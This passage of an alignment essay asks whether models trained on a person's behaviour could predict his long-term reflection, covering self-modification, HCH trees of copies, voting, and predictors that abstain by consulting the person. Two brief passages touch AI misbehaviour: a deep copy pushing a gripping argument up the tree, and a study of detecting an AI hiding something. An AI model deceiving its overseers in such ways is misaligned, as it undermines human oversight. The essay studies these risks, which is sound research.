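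A behavioural predictor has no access to Fred's state, *s*. From records of Fred in his original state, *s₀*, it learns to approximate *g(y | x, s₀)*, but after he makes change *M*, the correct probabilities are *g(y | x, M(s₀))*. This is concept shift, so *λ* in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is large if the models receive only the situation, *x*. Adding "Fred has made change *M*" to the input helps only if the predictor has learned what *M* does.

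Behavioural data can show how Fred responds today and which changes he says he would like to make. They can also show what a change does, if other people have made it and someone recorded their behaviour before and after. But they reveal Fred's state only as far as it affects the recorded behaviour, and the result of a change may depend on parts of his state that the data don't reveal.

Suppose Fred can take a small reward now or wait for a larger one. If *t* is the strength of his temptation and *r* is the strength of his restraint, his chance of waiting is:

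1 / (1 + eᵗ⁻ʳ)

A Fred with a temptation of 1 and a restraint of 2 waits 73% of the time. So does a Fred with a temptation of 4 and a restraint of 5. If a drug halves temptation, the first Fred waits 82% of the time and the second 95%. We could not tell them apart from their choices before the drug, however many we observed, because those choices depend only on the difference between restraint and temptation.

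### Changes with and without precedents

Researchers have before-and-after records for habits and therapy. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* describes a randomized trial of 1,523 adults that tested a three-month coaching app. Users talked to a chatbot twice a day about a personality trait they had chosen to change. Most wanted to feel less negative emotion, be more conscientious or be more outgoing. Users reported more change in their chosen trait than a comparison group did. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites a meta-analysis of 207 clinical studies in which treatment reduced neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, and increased extraversion. Most of the change came in the first few weeks.

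A predictor trained on such records could estimate how therapy would change Fred's questionnaire answers. It would have less evidence about his values, since someone can become calmer without changing his view of promises. The clinical studies also covered only 24 weeks on average, and Fred could spend years making one change after another.

Some drugs have precedents too. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* gives the example of people who drink to lower their inhibitions, choosing to become someone who makes decisions they would otherwise avoid. There is plenty of writing about drunk people, so a predictor could probably simulate a drunk Fred quite well. It would have much less evidence about a drug nobody has taken.

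Editing memories is harder to simulate. Suppose Fred erases his memories of how his father explained away broken promises. A developer could delete every mention of the father from the record in the prompt, but the predictor would be simulating Fred from less information, rather than simulating a Fred who has forgotten. Someone who forgets an event may keep the distrust it caused. An accurate prediction would have to account for how far Fred's dislike of clever excuses depends on remembering his father, which even Fred may not know.

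The developer can easily copy Fred by running the predictor twice from the same history, but merging the copies is harder. If one copy has concluded that promises can lapse and the other that they can't, the merged Fred would remember sincerely reaching both conclusions, a position no one has ever been in. If the developer puts both records in the prompt, the predictor may instead simulate someone who has read about both conclusions but doesn't remember reaching either.

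### "Become more patient"

Suppose Fred decides to become more patient. Psychologists measure impatience by delay discounting, the amount by which a reward loses value because it comes later. In a common model, a reward *A* after a delay *D* is now worth:

*A* / (1 + *kD*)

The higher *k* is, the less patient the person. If Fred's *k* is 0.05 per day, £100 in 30 days is worth £40 to him now, so he would rather have £50 today. If he halves his *k*, the £100 is worth £57 and he waits for it.

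This description of the change refers only to behaviour, and many people already have the lower *k*. Studies have also tested how people become more patient. In *Mix and Match* (O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein, 2018), which had 160 participants, those who imagined events in their own future discounted delayed rewards less than those who thought about recent events. Remembering the past is less effective. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) found that it reduced discounting by some measures and comparisons but not others.

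A predictor therefore has relevant evidence, but it can't just give Fred the answers of people who have always been patient. They may also differ from him in upbringing and income, so using their answers could change more about him than he intended. The experiments measured choices between rewards, but a more patient Fred might also listen to an argument he would once have walked away from, which could change his later views on almost anything. To learn about such effects, a developer would have to follow people who became more patient and ask them about much more than money, which would be expensive but feasible.

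### "Double my working memory"

Suppose Fred doubles his working memory, from four ideas at a time to eight. He used to check an argument with seven linked premises piece by piece. Now he can consider all seven at once, and he may notice for the first time that two of them conflict.

Doubling Fred's memory changes an internal part of him for which a behavioural predictor has no known variable. A language model can already refer back to many thousands of words in its prompt. It can imitate a man who loses track of long arguments by following the pattern in such men's words, without needing a store with room for four ideas. The developer therefore has nothing to double and can only write in the prompt that Fred's memory has doubled. The model's prediction is then only a guess based on what people have written about clever people.

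The closest human data are only loosely comparable to doubling Fred's memory. *The Effects of Financial Education on Impulsive Decision Making* describes experiments by Hinson and colleagues in which people made more impulsive choices while another task occupied their working memory. In a study by Bickel and colleagues, 4–15 sessions of memory training reduced delay discounting in people with stimulant problems, while sham training didn't. These results only weakly suggest that a doubled memory would make Fred more patient, because distracting someone for a few minutes only reduces the memory they have available, and training may not enlarge it much. A 2019 meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues, listed in the *‘DNB’ directory* of research on memory exercises, found that training working memory doesn't improve older adults' cognitive skills.

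Some people naturally have excellent memories, but they have had decades to develop interests and habits that suit a memory like that. Fred would get his all at once, and the rest of his mind would stay as it was. IAI's *The hidden risks of Neuralink* warns that cognitive functions depend on each other, so enhancing one may have unforeseen side effects. Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, may be a natural example of this dependence. People with it struggle with most intellectual tasks but often talk fluently, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. One theory is that the condition shrinks the back of the brain and spares the front, whose signals then dominate. If so, changing the balance between parts of the brain can change someone's character as well as their abilities.

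A developer could restate Fred's goal as remembering twice as many digits in a test. This would give the predictor a familiar quantity, but Fred could double his score by learning a trick for grouping digits, which wouldn't help him weigh a long argument. Describing the change by its effect on one test doesn't specify how it affects the rest of his thinking.

### Experiences that change what people want

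The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences change people's preferences in ways they can't foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two kinds of change. An experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches them what it is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way. It transforms them personally if it changes things like their core preferences and life goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, as an example of epistemic transformation. Becoming a parent is the standard example of an experience that also changes what someone cares about, and other parents can't tell them in advance what it will be like.

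*Experience Transformation and Imagination* describes the problem as imagining a later self from the inside, without crucial information about what that self will want. A predictor doesn't have to do this. Many people have become parents, and a model with good records of them from before and after could forecast how a woman's priorities will change without representing what motherhood feels like. It might even predict the change better than she would, as *Preference Discovery* cites research by Loewenstein and Adler showing that people fail to predict changes in their own tastes. Paul's argument is therefore a reason not to rely on Fred's own forecast of how a change will affect him, but it doesn't rule out prediction from other people's experience.

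Brain injury, psychedelic drugs, religious conversion and ageing also provide evidence of how values change, though each is an imperfect guide to self-modification. An injury can change someone suddenly, but it usually damages abilities, and nobody chose it as an improvement. People who take psychedelics or join a religion often do choose the experience, but they may already have been changing. To isolate the effect of the experience, researchers would need to know how similar people changed without it. Ageing affects everyone, but it takes decades and comes with illness, bereavement and a changing society. These cases may help a predictor with similar changes, but they offer little evidence about the effects of doubling someone's memory or merging two lives.

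### Different orders, different Freds

Even a model that predicted the effect of every change might not produce a single answer, because the result can depend on the order in which Fred makes the changes. Suppose he gives loyalty a weight of 6 and compassion a weight of 4, and the two often conflict. He wants to become twice as compassionate, and he also wants to remove whichever motive is weaker so that he stops feeling torn.

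| Order of changes | After one change | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Double compassion, then remove the weaker motive | Loyalty 6, compassion 8 | Compassion 8 |
| Remove the weaker motive, then double compassion | Loyalty 6, compassion 0 | Loyalty 6 |

In both cases, Fred makes the same two changes, and he wanted both at the start. One order leaves him with no loyalty and the other with no compassion. With ten changes there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, though many may produce the same result.

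The compassionate Fred and the loyal Fred can each be glad of the process that led to their present values, so asking the final Fred whether he approves of it doesn't distinguish between them. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes criteria of this kind as self-referential, because the process ends when its result meets its own standards. Brainwashing could also meet such a criterion, since a brainwashed person may approve of having been brainwashed.

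More information might not settle the matter either. Today's Fred could know exactly where each order leads and still have to choose. He might be as torn between the two orders as he is between loyalty and compassion, or his answer might depend on which book he had just read.

Fred could try each life and then compare them. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern Branwen's outline of a 1994 paper by the philosopher David Sobel, considers two kinds of judge who might do this. A "serial" judge lives one life after another, but remembers too much to experience each new life as an ordinary person would. An "amnesia" judge forgets each life before starting the next, and may reach contradictory verdicts. Branwen replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, which is more than we ask of any other method. One commenter adds that if well-informed versions of a person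 prefer different lives, those lives may be incomparable.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how we can compare the lives of the different people we would become. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity each take a particular kind of person to appreciate fully. Someone who could appreciate both might lack the settled character needed to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a judge is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

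Chance events can also make two runs of the real Fred diverge, but in that case a developer can aim to predict how likely each conclusion is. When Fred changes his own mind from within, those probabilities also depend on which changes the rules allow and in what order, and someone has to choose the rules. Once they have, a model can be right or wrong about what the procedure would produce, but until then "what Fred would want after reflection" may not have a single answer.

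The different orders may still lead Fred to many of the same conclusions. If he comes to reject cruelty by nearly every route, and the routes differ only in how he ends up weighing loyalty, an AI could act on his rejection of cruelty and leave the question of loyalty open. Yudkowsky proposed similar caution for extrapolations with too much spread. But a developer needs a model that can follow Fred along these routes to find out how much their conclusions overlap.

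### Restricting the changes

A reflection procedure could forbid Fred from modifying himself, or delay this until he has thought for several years. The predictor would then avoid the changes it is least able to simulate. A delay could also fix part of the order in which he learns and changes, for example by requiring him to learn about a motive before he removes it.

There is a case for such limits even with a perfect model. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if an agent anticipates the consequences of each change and judges them by its current goals. Fred can't reliably anticipate the consequences, and by the tenth change his current goals may differ from his original ones. Suppose each version of Fred keeps 98% of what the previous version valued. After 50 changes,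 only about 36% of the original Fred's values would be left, although no single change looked alarming.

But a ban could prevent changes Fred might want to make, such as getting rid of his hatred of Steve before deciding anything else. Deciding what the ban should cover is also hard, because a drink, a course of therapy and a year in a monastery can all change how someone judges arguments, and people sometimes choose them for that reason. The choice of what to ban affects what Fred will conclude.

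Fred may not need the more exotic changes. He can write the seven premises in a notebook instead of enlarging his memory, and wait until he is calm before deciding. Norlin suggests a similarly modest version of full information, in which a person knows everything they are capable of knowing instead of everything there is to know. People have made changes on this scale before, so researchers could measure their effects. But Fred might miss conclusions that only a cleverer Fred could reach. This probably matters little when he is deciding whether to forgive Steve, but it might matter a lot if he is deciding what an AI should value.

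If larger changes are necessary, an emulation-grade model could make them from inside and calculate how the altered Fred would behave. That still wouldn't tell us whether the altered Fred's desires have any authority over the original. Murphy (1999) describes Rosati's worry that informing someone may change them so much that their new desires have no such authority. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion. His information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. He wants his original self to convert too, but the original can reasonably refuse.

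The minimal condition Shemmer proposes for such advice is that someone the original person has good reason to trust could, in principle, see the justification for it. A Fred with a doubled memory might meet it if he finds a contradiction that a trustworthy friend can check on paper. The Fred who lost his loyalty would find it harder to meet if his only justification is that he now cares only about compassion.

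Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their better-informed selves wanted for them. A developer can ask Fred today whether he would accept the judgment of a Fred who had spent a year in therapy, doubled his memory or merged with a copy of himself. His answers would be ordinary behaviour, which a behavioural predictor can learn to forecast.

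## Can long reflection be built from short steps, with the real person consulted on the way?

A behavioural predictor is most reliable when it predicts what Fred would say today, in a situation like those on record. Two proposals aim to use a predictor to simulate years of reflection while staying close to these conditions. One divides the reflection into short consultations, and the other has the predictor stop and ask the real Fred when it is unsure.

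### Fred and his copies

Christiano's scheme for dividing up the work is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person answering a question with the help of a machine, which answers further questions exactly as that person would. The person it imitates has the same machine, and so on without end. Nobody can build a perfect imitation, so the practical version uses a predictor's best guess at what the person would answer if they could consult the same predictor.

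Suppose Fred has £100,000 and wants to know whether he ought to give most of it away. Each copy of Fred has half an hour and may put three questions to other copies. The top copy asks how much good the money would do, whether he would come to resent the decision, and whether he already owes any of it to someone. The copy who gets the last question remembers promising his niece £10,000 for a college course. She has since switched to one that costs £6,000, so he asks whether he still owes her the difference. A copy on the bottom level says no, because the promise was to pay for her course. The middle copy reports a debt of £6,000, and the top copy sets that sum aside before considering what to do with the rest.

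These two levels take 13 half-hours in all. Ten levels would take 88,573 half-hours, more than the 58,400 in ten years of eight-hour days, but no copy would think for longer than 30 minutes.

A friend might ask Fred the question about the niece over coffee, but deeper trees need stranger questions. For example, two copies may disagree because one counts a duty twice when it comes from both a promise and family, and a third copy then has to decide whether that is a mistake. Nobody has ever asked Fred that question, and he has never worked as one of thousands of copies of himself.

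Christiano proposed a way to train the predictor on such questions. About 1% of the time, the real Fred answers a practice question himself, consulting the predictor just as a copy would, and the predictor learns from his answer. The practice questions come from the predictor's own predictions of what the copies will ask. Random strings of text would not work, because nearly all of them would be gibberish, and a predictor could answer 99.999% of them correctly while failing on every question that made sense. If the predictions are good, each question is about as likely in training as in use, which removes most of the covariate shift for a single consultation. With 10,000 questions in the tree, the real Fred would need to answer about 100, which would take a little over six days.

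### Answers that further thought leaves unchanged

HCH developed from Christiano's earlier idea of considered judgment. Let *J* be any machine that answers questions, and let *R(J)* be the answers Fred would write if he had a few days for each question and could consult *J* about any other. *R(J)* should usually be better than *J*, since Fred can check and combine what *J* tells him. His considered judgment is a machine for which

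*J* = *R(J)*

so that a few more days of thought, with all of these answers available, would change none of them. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. At least one always exists if the machine may answer at random.

In chess, considered judgment could be perfect. To find out whether White can force a win, Fred lists White's moves and asks *J* whether each one leads to a won position. *J* answers by the same method until the game reaches checkmate, where the answer is obvious.

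Moral questions may have no such end point. Suppose Fred considers whether forgiveness requires an apology and whether resentment is justified until someone apologizes, and he answers each question by asking the other and repeating the reply. Then "yes" to both is a fixed point, and so is "no" to both. Further thought would leave either pair unchanged, so stability alone doesn't show which is right. A tree with a bottom level avoids this circle because the copies of Fred at the bottom have to answer without help.

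Christiano himself raised another objection, that a four-year-old who consulted copies of himself about political economy would probably do no better than his first guess. Adults have an advantage because they know to ask how to approach a question. Christiano thought this might be enough for an adult's considered judgment to keep improving on many subjects, but he wasn't certain.

### How mistakes travel up the tree

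Suppose a copy makes a mistake of his own 5% of the time, and each wrong answer he receives misleads him 20% of the time. With three questions per copy, his chance of being wrong is at most:

5% + 3 × 20% × (chance that a copy one level down is wrong)

This gives a limit of 5% at the bottom, 8% one level up and 9.8% at the top of a two-level tree. The limit never exceeds 12.5%, however deep the tree gets. If wrong answers mislead him half the time, the limit goes from 5% to 12.5% to 23.75%, and keeps rising with depth until it is useless. The result depends on whether Fred catches mistakes faster than his copies make them.

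The simplest remedy is to ask several copies of the model and take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model produced one move, and the system accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every alternative. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often signs of confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

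If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with one wrong answer, the chance that it is first to get *k* votes ahead is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With a *p* of 99.9% and a *k* of 3, the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, an error would be almost certain.

The formula assumes that votes are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. Fred's copies would have to find their own strategy. They also share biases because they all come from one predictor. Suppose the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 55% on a question to which the real Fred would more often say "no". Requiring a lead of 20 votes raises the probability that "yes" wins to 98%. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of AI agents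 that work out value-added tax, warns that errors in divided work are rarely independent, because one wrong classification can bias several later steps.

The tree may also favour persuasive mistakes, as any exchange of arguments between copies does. A copy far down the tree might ignore his own question and report that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to hear a certain argument. If the argument is gripping enough, each copy above him passes it on until it reaches the top.

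### Is a tree of short thinkers like one person who thinks for years?

AI safety researchers have disagreed about this in online discussions of HCH. One compared the tree to choosing a place to live. With enough time, a person could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and check each for safety, price and things to do. Many copies of the person could instead check one feature of one neighbourhood each and pass their findings up the tree. Another researcher saw no reason to expect the same benefits from the tree as from one person thinking for a long time, and called it an infinite bureaucracy. A third said that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH at least gives the phrase a definite meaning. We also couldn't assume that someone who really lived for 10,000 years would stay trustworthy.

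Some of them needed only the weaker claim that a large team of copies could be as capable as an expert. That capability may be enough for building a useful AI. To work out idealized preferences, the team also has to reach the conclusions Fred would reach, and the half-hour limit matters more for that.

The Fred whose doubts last gives up his principle about promises after thinking about it on his own for 100 half-hours. In the tree, 88,573 copies each start with no doubt and finish with one unit of doubt, so none gives up the principle. They could write in their notes that they feel slightly uneasy, but reading that thousands of others felt uneasy is a different experience from 50 hours of growing doubt, and the training data don't show whether the two would have the same effect. Two years of looking after a sick parent might change Fred in ways that are even harder to put into notes.

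A developer could define Fred's idealized preferences as whatever the tree concludes. Any difference between the tree's conclusions and those Fred would reach over ten years of his life would then no longer count as an error. Christiano came close to this definition when he called HCH the best precise model he knew of a person's enlightened judgment, though he also called it "pretty problematic". Fred might still ask why he should accept the tree's conclusions as his own.

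### Experiments with divided work

Experiments can test whether people can divide up hard thinking. In a relay held in 2018, 103 programmers took turns at mathematical programming problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed over notes and code to someone new. They started 40 problems and solved four. One chain of 41 people failed to find a mistake that was in a single line of code, because ten minutes was hardly enough to understand the problem. Most of the programmers were new to the format and many problems got only a few turns, so practised teams might do much better.

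Ought (2020) tested trees of arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree. The claim counted as true only if every step seemed likely to the judges. The results cover 49 trees and 2,722 judgments.

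| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 55% | 100% (2 claims) | 8% |
| Claim and quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 91% | 42% |

The trees helped, since rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and other rules reduced the last accuracy figure to 59% or 55%. The difference between the two kinds of tree could also be due to chance.

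Some of the errors occurred because the meaning was spread across the whole review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Several remarks elsewhere made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation could show this. A copy of Fred who sees only one piece of a moral problem could make the same sort of mistake.

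In more recent experiments, a language model divides the work. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, break each question into about nine parts. People answered the parts where its confidence was lowest, and the model combined the answers. On questions that were hard for the model, people's accuracy rose by 10 points for factual searches, 25 for long texts and 18 for a set of very difficult expert questions, but fell by 42 points for graduate-level science. These figures are rough, because only 122 questions across eight datasets were left for testing.

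Dividing up the task of detecting deception didn't help at all. Given a conversation in which an AI might be hiding something while it talked about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was being deceptive. Fred's tree could fail in the same way if the top copy turns a question about what he owes his niece into several questions about college fees.

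Work may be especially hard to divide when each step depends on the last. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites a study in which several AI agents sharing a strictly sequential planning task performed 39–70% worse than one agent working alone.

None of these tasks involved moral reflection, where a copy may be unable to tell whether an answer is right even after breaking the question down. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that dividing a vague problem often leaves vague parts, such as how much weight a piece of evidence deserves, and that experts may disagree about those too. It says division is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether that is true of hard AI alignment research is an open question. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification, which trains a model to approximate a tree like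 HCH, among the methods that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

### A predictor that knows when to ask

Abstention means that a predictor declines to answer when it isn't sure enough. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a predictor that abstains by asking the person it imitates. It keeps many models of the person, each weighted by how probable it is given the person's behaviour so far. For each possible response, it uses the lowest probability that any of the top-weighted models gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the person.

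Suppose the predictor takes two models of Fred seriously:

| | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Second model | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Predictor's own response | 50% | 20% | 5% |

The last row adds up to 75%, so the predictor asks Fred 25% of the time.

This method handles the case of the two Freds, one whose doubts fade and one whose doubts last. The two models agree in every half-hour conversation, so the predictor has no reason to consult Fred. After 50 hours of thought about promises, one model might give a 99% chance that he defends his principle and the other a 99% chance that he gives it up. The lower of the two models' probabilities is then 1% for each outcome, and the predictor asks Fred the remaining 98% of the time. A single model trained on the same conversations might have predicted the wrong outcome with high confidence.

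Cohen and colleagues proved that their predictor consults the person less and less often, and that its responses approach the person's. If the person would be extremely unlikely to cause some disaster, the predictor is unlikely to cause it too, although the upper bound on its probability of doing so shrinks much more slowly than the person's probability. The method works in a single run without restarts, unlike DAgger, which learns from repeated runs.

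The proof requires the true model of the person to be among those the predictor considers. Let *w* be the weight this model has at the start, and let *α* be the threshold for taking a model seriously, where a lower *α* lets in more models. The chance that the predictor always takes the true model seriously is at least:

1 − *α*/*w*

If *w* is one in a million and *α* is one in 100 million, this is 99%. But nobody knows *w* in advance, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a program will never match a real person exactly. The guarantee about questions is also weak in practice. With these values and two possible responses, it would allow the predictor to ask Fred about all 1.75 million remarks in a ten-year reflection.

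Their small test went far better than the guarantee required. A simulated travel agent chose the features of restaurants for three fussy clients, and the predictor had about half a million candidate models of the agent's habits. The predictor consulted the agent about 487 times over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which needed a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. But the true model was always among the half million, which wouldn't be the case with Fred.

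Developers can't list every possible Fred, so they would probably rely on a language model's own confidence. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues tested whether confidence shows when to prefer a person's answer. They collected answers to 3,957 questions from 416 people and several models. Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and committees of three people 62.5%, but they made different mistakes, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. On average, the study's rules for choosing between a person and a model did slightly worse than always using the better of the two. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time and Gemini 68%, where chance is 50%. For the deception tasks in the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better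 than chance.

Asking several language models instead of one would help only if their answers differed when they were wrong. If their answers all drifted towards those of the average person, the models would give the same answer about Fred even when it was wrong, so nobody would consult him.

### The question today's Fred can't answer

Even if a predictor could always identify when to consult the real person, he would have to do the reflection himself before he could answer properly. For example, if Fred is asked after 50 simulated hours whether he still believes in his principle, he can say what he thinks today, but he has to spend 50 hours thinking to say what he would think after 50 hours. If the predictor first needs his input in year ten of the simulation, he would need ten years to give a proper answer.

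The guarantee doesn't help here, because it covers a person who responds to the whole history so far. As with DAgger, the real Fred has only read about that history, so his answers would train the predictor to predict how he reacts to reading about it rather than living through it.

His answers would still have some use. He knows whether the simulation portrays his father accurately, and he can object if the simulated Fred starts treating people in a way that appals him. But an objection may mean either that the simulation has gone wrong or that today's Fred hasn't yet had the thoughts that would change his mind, and he can't always tell which.

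Christiano later considered letting people do the reflection themselves. An AI would keep them safe and their options open while they worked out what they wanted, then do as they concluded. At short intervals, perhaps every hour, each person would judge how much of what they valued had been lost through changes in themselves since the last check. The AI's score would be the remaining fractions multiplied together, then multiplied by a final rating that people gave its conduct once they were wise enough to judge it. Losing even 0.01% an hour would leave only about 5% after ten years of eight-hour days, so the AI would have a strong reason not to interfere with anyone's thinking. It could follow this policy while very unsure of what people would eventually want, so it would need much less predictive ability. But people would have to wait for their own conclusions, and Christiano considered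 the scoring rule only a starting point, with many problems.

### Longer and longer tests

Real reflection could also help developers trust a predictor over longer periods of reflection. Volunteers would spend a week thinking about a question under the conditions the proposal specifies. Before they finished, a predictor trained only on shorter records would forecast each person's conclusion. The developer would compare the forecasts with the results, retrain the predictor on the week-long records, and then repeat the process with periods of a month, four months and a year.

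A week is just long enough to see Fred's lasting doubts reach their limit. If the limit were 1,000 units instead of 100, he would give up his principle after 500 hours, at the end of the ninth week, and a month-long test would not reveal this. Going from one year to ten would also be a much bigger jump than any in the tests the predictor had passed.

The tests would also need many people. A predictor that is right about all of 30 volunteers could still be wrong about 10% of people like them. Under Foster and colleagues' result, stronger assurance would require about 1,400 complete records, even for people who always respond to the same situation in the same way. If each record covered a month, they would take 336,000 hours of thought and cost about $5 million at the $15 an hour that Shi and colleagues paid, a small sum for a large AI company. The same number of ten-year records would cost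 about $600 million and take at least ten years to collect.

Longer tests would also make the tree of copies more useful. Once a predictor had passed tests lasting a month, each copy could think for a month instead of half an hour. If the real Fred's doubts would build until he gave up his principle after 50 hours, a copy of him would then do the same within a single consultation. Less of his thinking would also have to be condensed into notes.

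Neither the tree nor the tests can supply records of changes that no volunteer is able to make, such as doubling their working memory.

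## Does the shift force a model as detailed as an emulation?

With an emulation-grade model of Fred, a developer could double his working memory inside the model and run it to see what he does. The model could also carry his doubts from one year to the next, although nobody has ever recorded a person reflecting for that long. These advantages suggest an argument that nothing less detailed will do:

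1. The model's answer has to be right in situations far from anything in its training data.
2. Only a model that reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour stays right in such situations.
3. A model can reproduce those causes only by representing the brain in fine detail.

If all three premises are true, predicting long reflection requires something like a brain emulation. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together about 51%.

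*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this argument with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can copy the writer's style and opinions, but it will probably fail in new situations, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

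The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying brains into software. They describe a system by its state *x*, its input *I* and two rules:

next state = *f*(*I*, *x*)

output = *g*(*x*)

A model simulates the system if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the system if it also has the same *f*, apart from how the states are labelled. The fading and lasting models of Fred's doubts simulate each other perfectly for half an hour, but neither emulates the other because they update his doubt by different rules.

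### The conclusion may matter more than the path

To act on Fred's conclusion, an AI doesn't need to know everything he thought on the way. We can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without being able to predict the moves. If reflection tends to converge, a crude model might similarly get Fred's conclusion right while getting most of his thoughts wrong.

Suppose Fred's opinion about charity, on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at 0.3 and moves 10% of the remaining distance towards 0.8 each month. After ten years, it is almost exactly 0.8. A bad model might start him at 0 and move him 3% of the remaining distance each month, but it would still put him at 0.78 after ten years.

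However, this model needs the value that Fred's opinion is heading for, which is 0.8. His opinion moves by only about 0.0001 in the first half-hour of thought, which is too little for a conversation to reveal the direction. A developer could avoid this problem if everyone's opinion converged on the same point, because the developer could then get that point from an argument about ethics instead of from data about Fred.

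The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares reflection to crossing a landscape of hills. The best values may be like a beacon on the highest hill, which a traveller on any smaller hill would notice and walk towards. Or travellers may stop on the first hill they reach. The post treats the beacon as possible, but not certain enough to bet the future of sentient life on.

How accurate a model must be far from the data therefore depends on the question. Accuracy there matters least when Fred would reach the same answer by almost any route, and most when his answer depends on his own history or on changes he makes to himself.

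### Predictors that generalize without a known mechanism

Some predictors work in new situations even though nobody built the underlying mechanism into them. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos and trained a neural network to predict the neurons' activity. The network then predicted responses to kinds of images that weren't in its training data, such as noise patterns, and needed little extra data to predict the activity of neurons in a new mouse. Although it was trained only on activity, what it learned about each neuron also helped predict the neuron's anatomical type and connections.

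This is good evidence that a model doesn't need a wiring diagram to generalize. However, the test involved covariate shift, since the images were new but the visual cortex was working as before. The network didn't have to predict how the cortex would respond after years of learning or a new drug. It also learned from recordings inside the brain, which contain much more information about the mechanism than a mouse's behaviour does.

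A developer could try the same approach with people. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists at Stanford plan to collect data over five years and use it to train a model of the human brain. The project's feasibility and the model's usefulness are still uncertain. Such a model would fall between a behavioural predictor and an emulation, because it would learn from the brain's activity without copying its parts.

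Centaur provides similar evidence from behaviour alone. Binz and colleagues changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, gave people three options instead of two in a gambling game, and tried logic problems, which were missing from the training data. In each case, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama. Training on choices also made the model's internal activity more similar to human brain activity, although the training data included no brain scans.

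Critics dispute what these results show about the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that reproduces people's behaviour must share some of their cognitive mechanisms. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to becoming a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur doesn't explain how people think, and it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people.

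If so, Centaur's accuracy could come partly from shortcuts, patterns that predict an answer without the reasons behind it. Suppose people in a gambling game repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A model that has learned only this habit is right 80% of the time. If the experimenter announces that everyone's favourite option now loses money, people will switch, but the model will still predict that they repeat their last choice. A developer can check for shortcuts by deleting the instructions from the prompt. If the predictions hardly get worse, the model made little use of them.

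A developer who wants to predict Fred doesn't need a good theory of cognition, so part of this criticism doesn't matter here. But without a known mechanism, the only reason to trust Centaur on a new kind of task is its success on earlier tasks. Those were all short experiments on people whose minds worked normally.

The claim that only causal models generalize is therefore too strong. It is still plausible that a predictor must learn something about a person's workings before it can be trusted when those workings change.

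### Could a predictor come to contain the mechanism?

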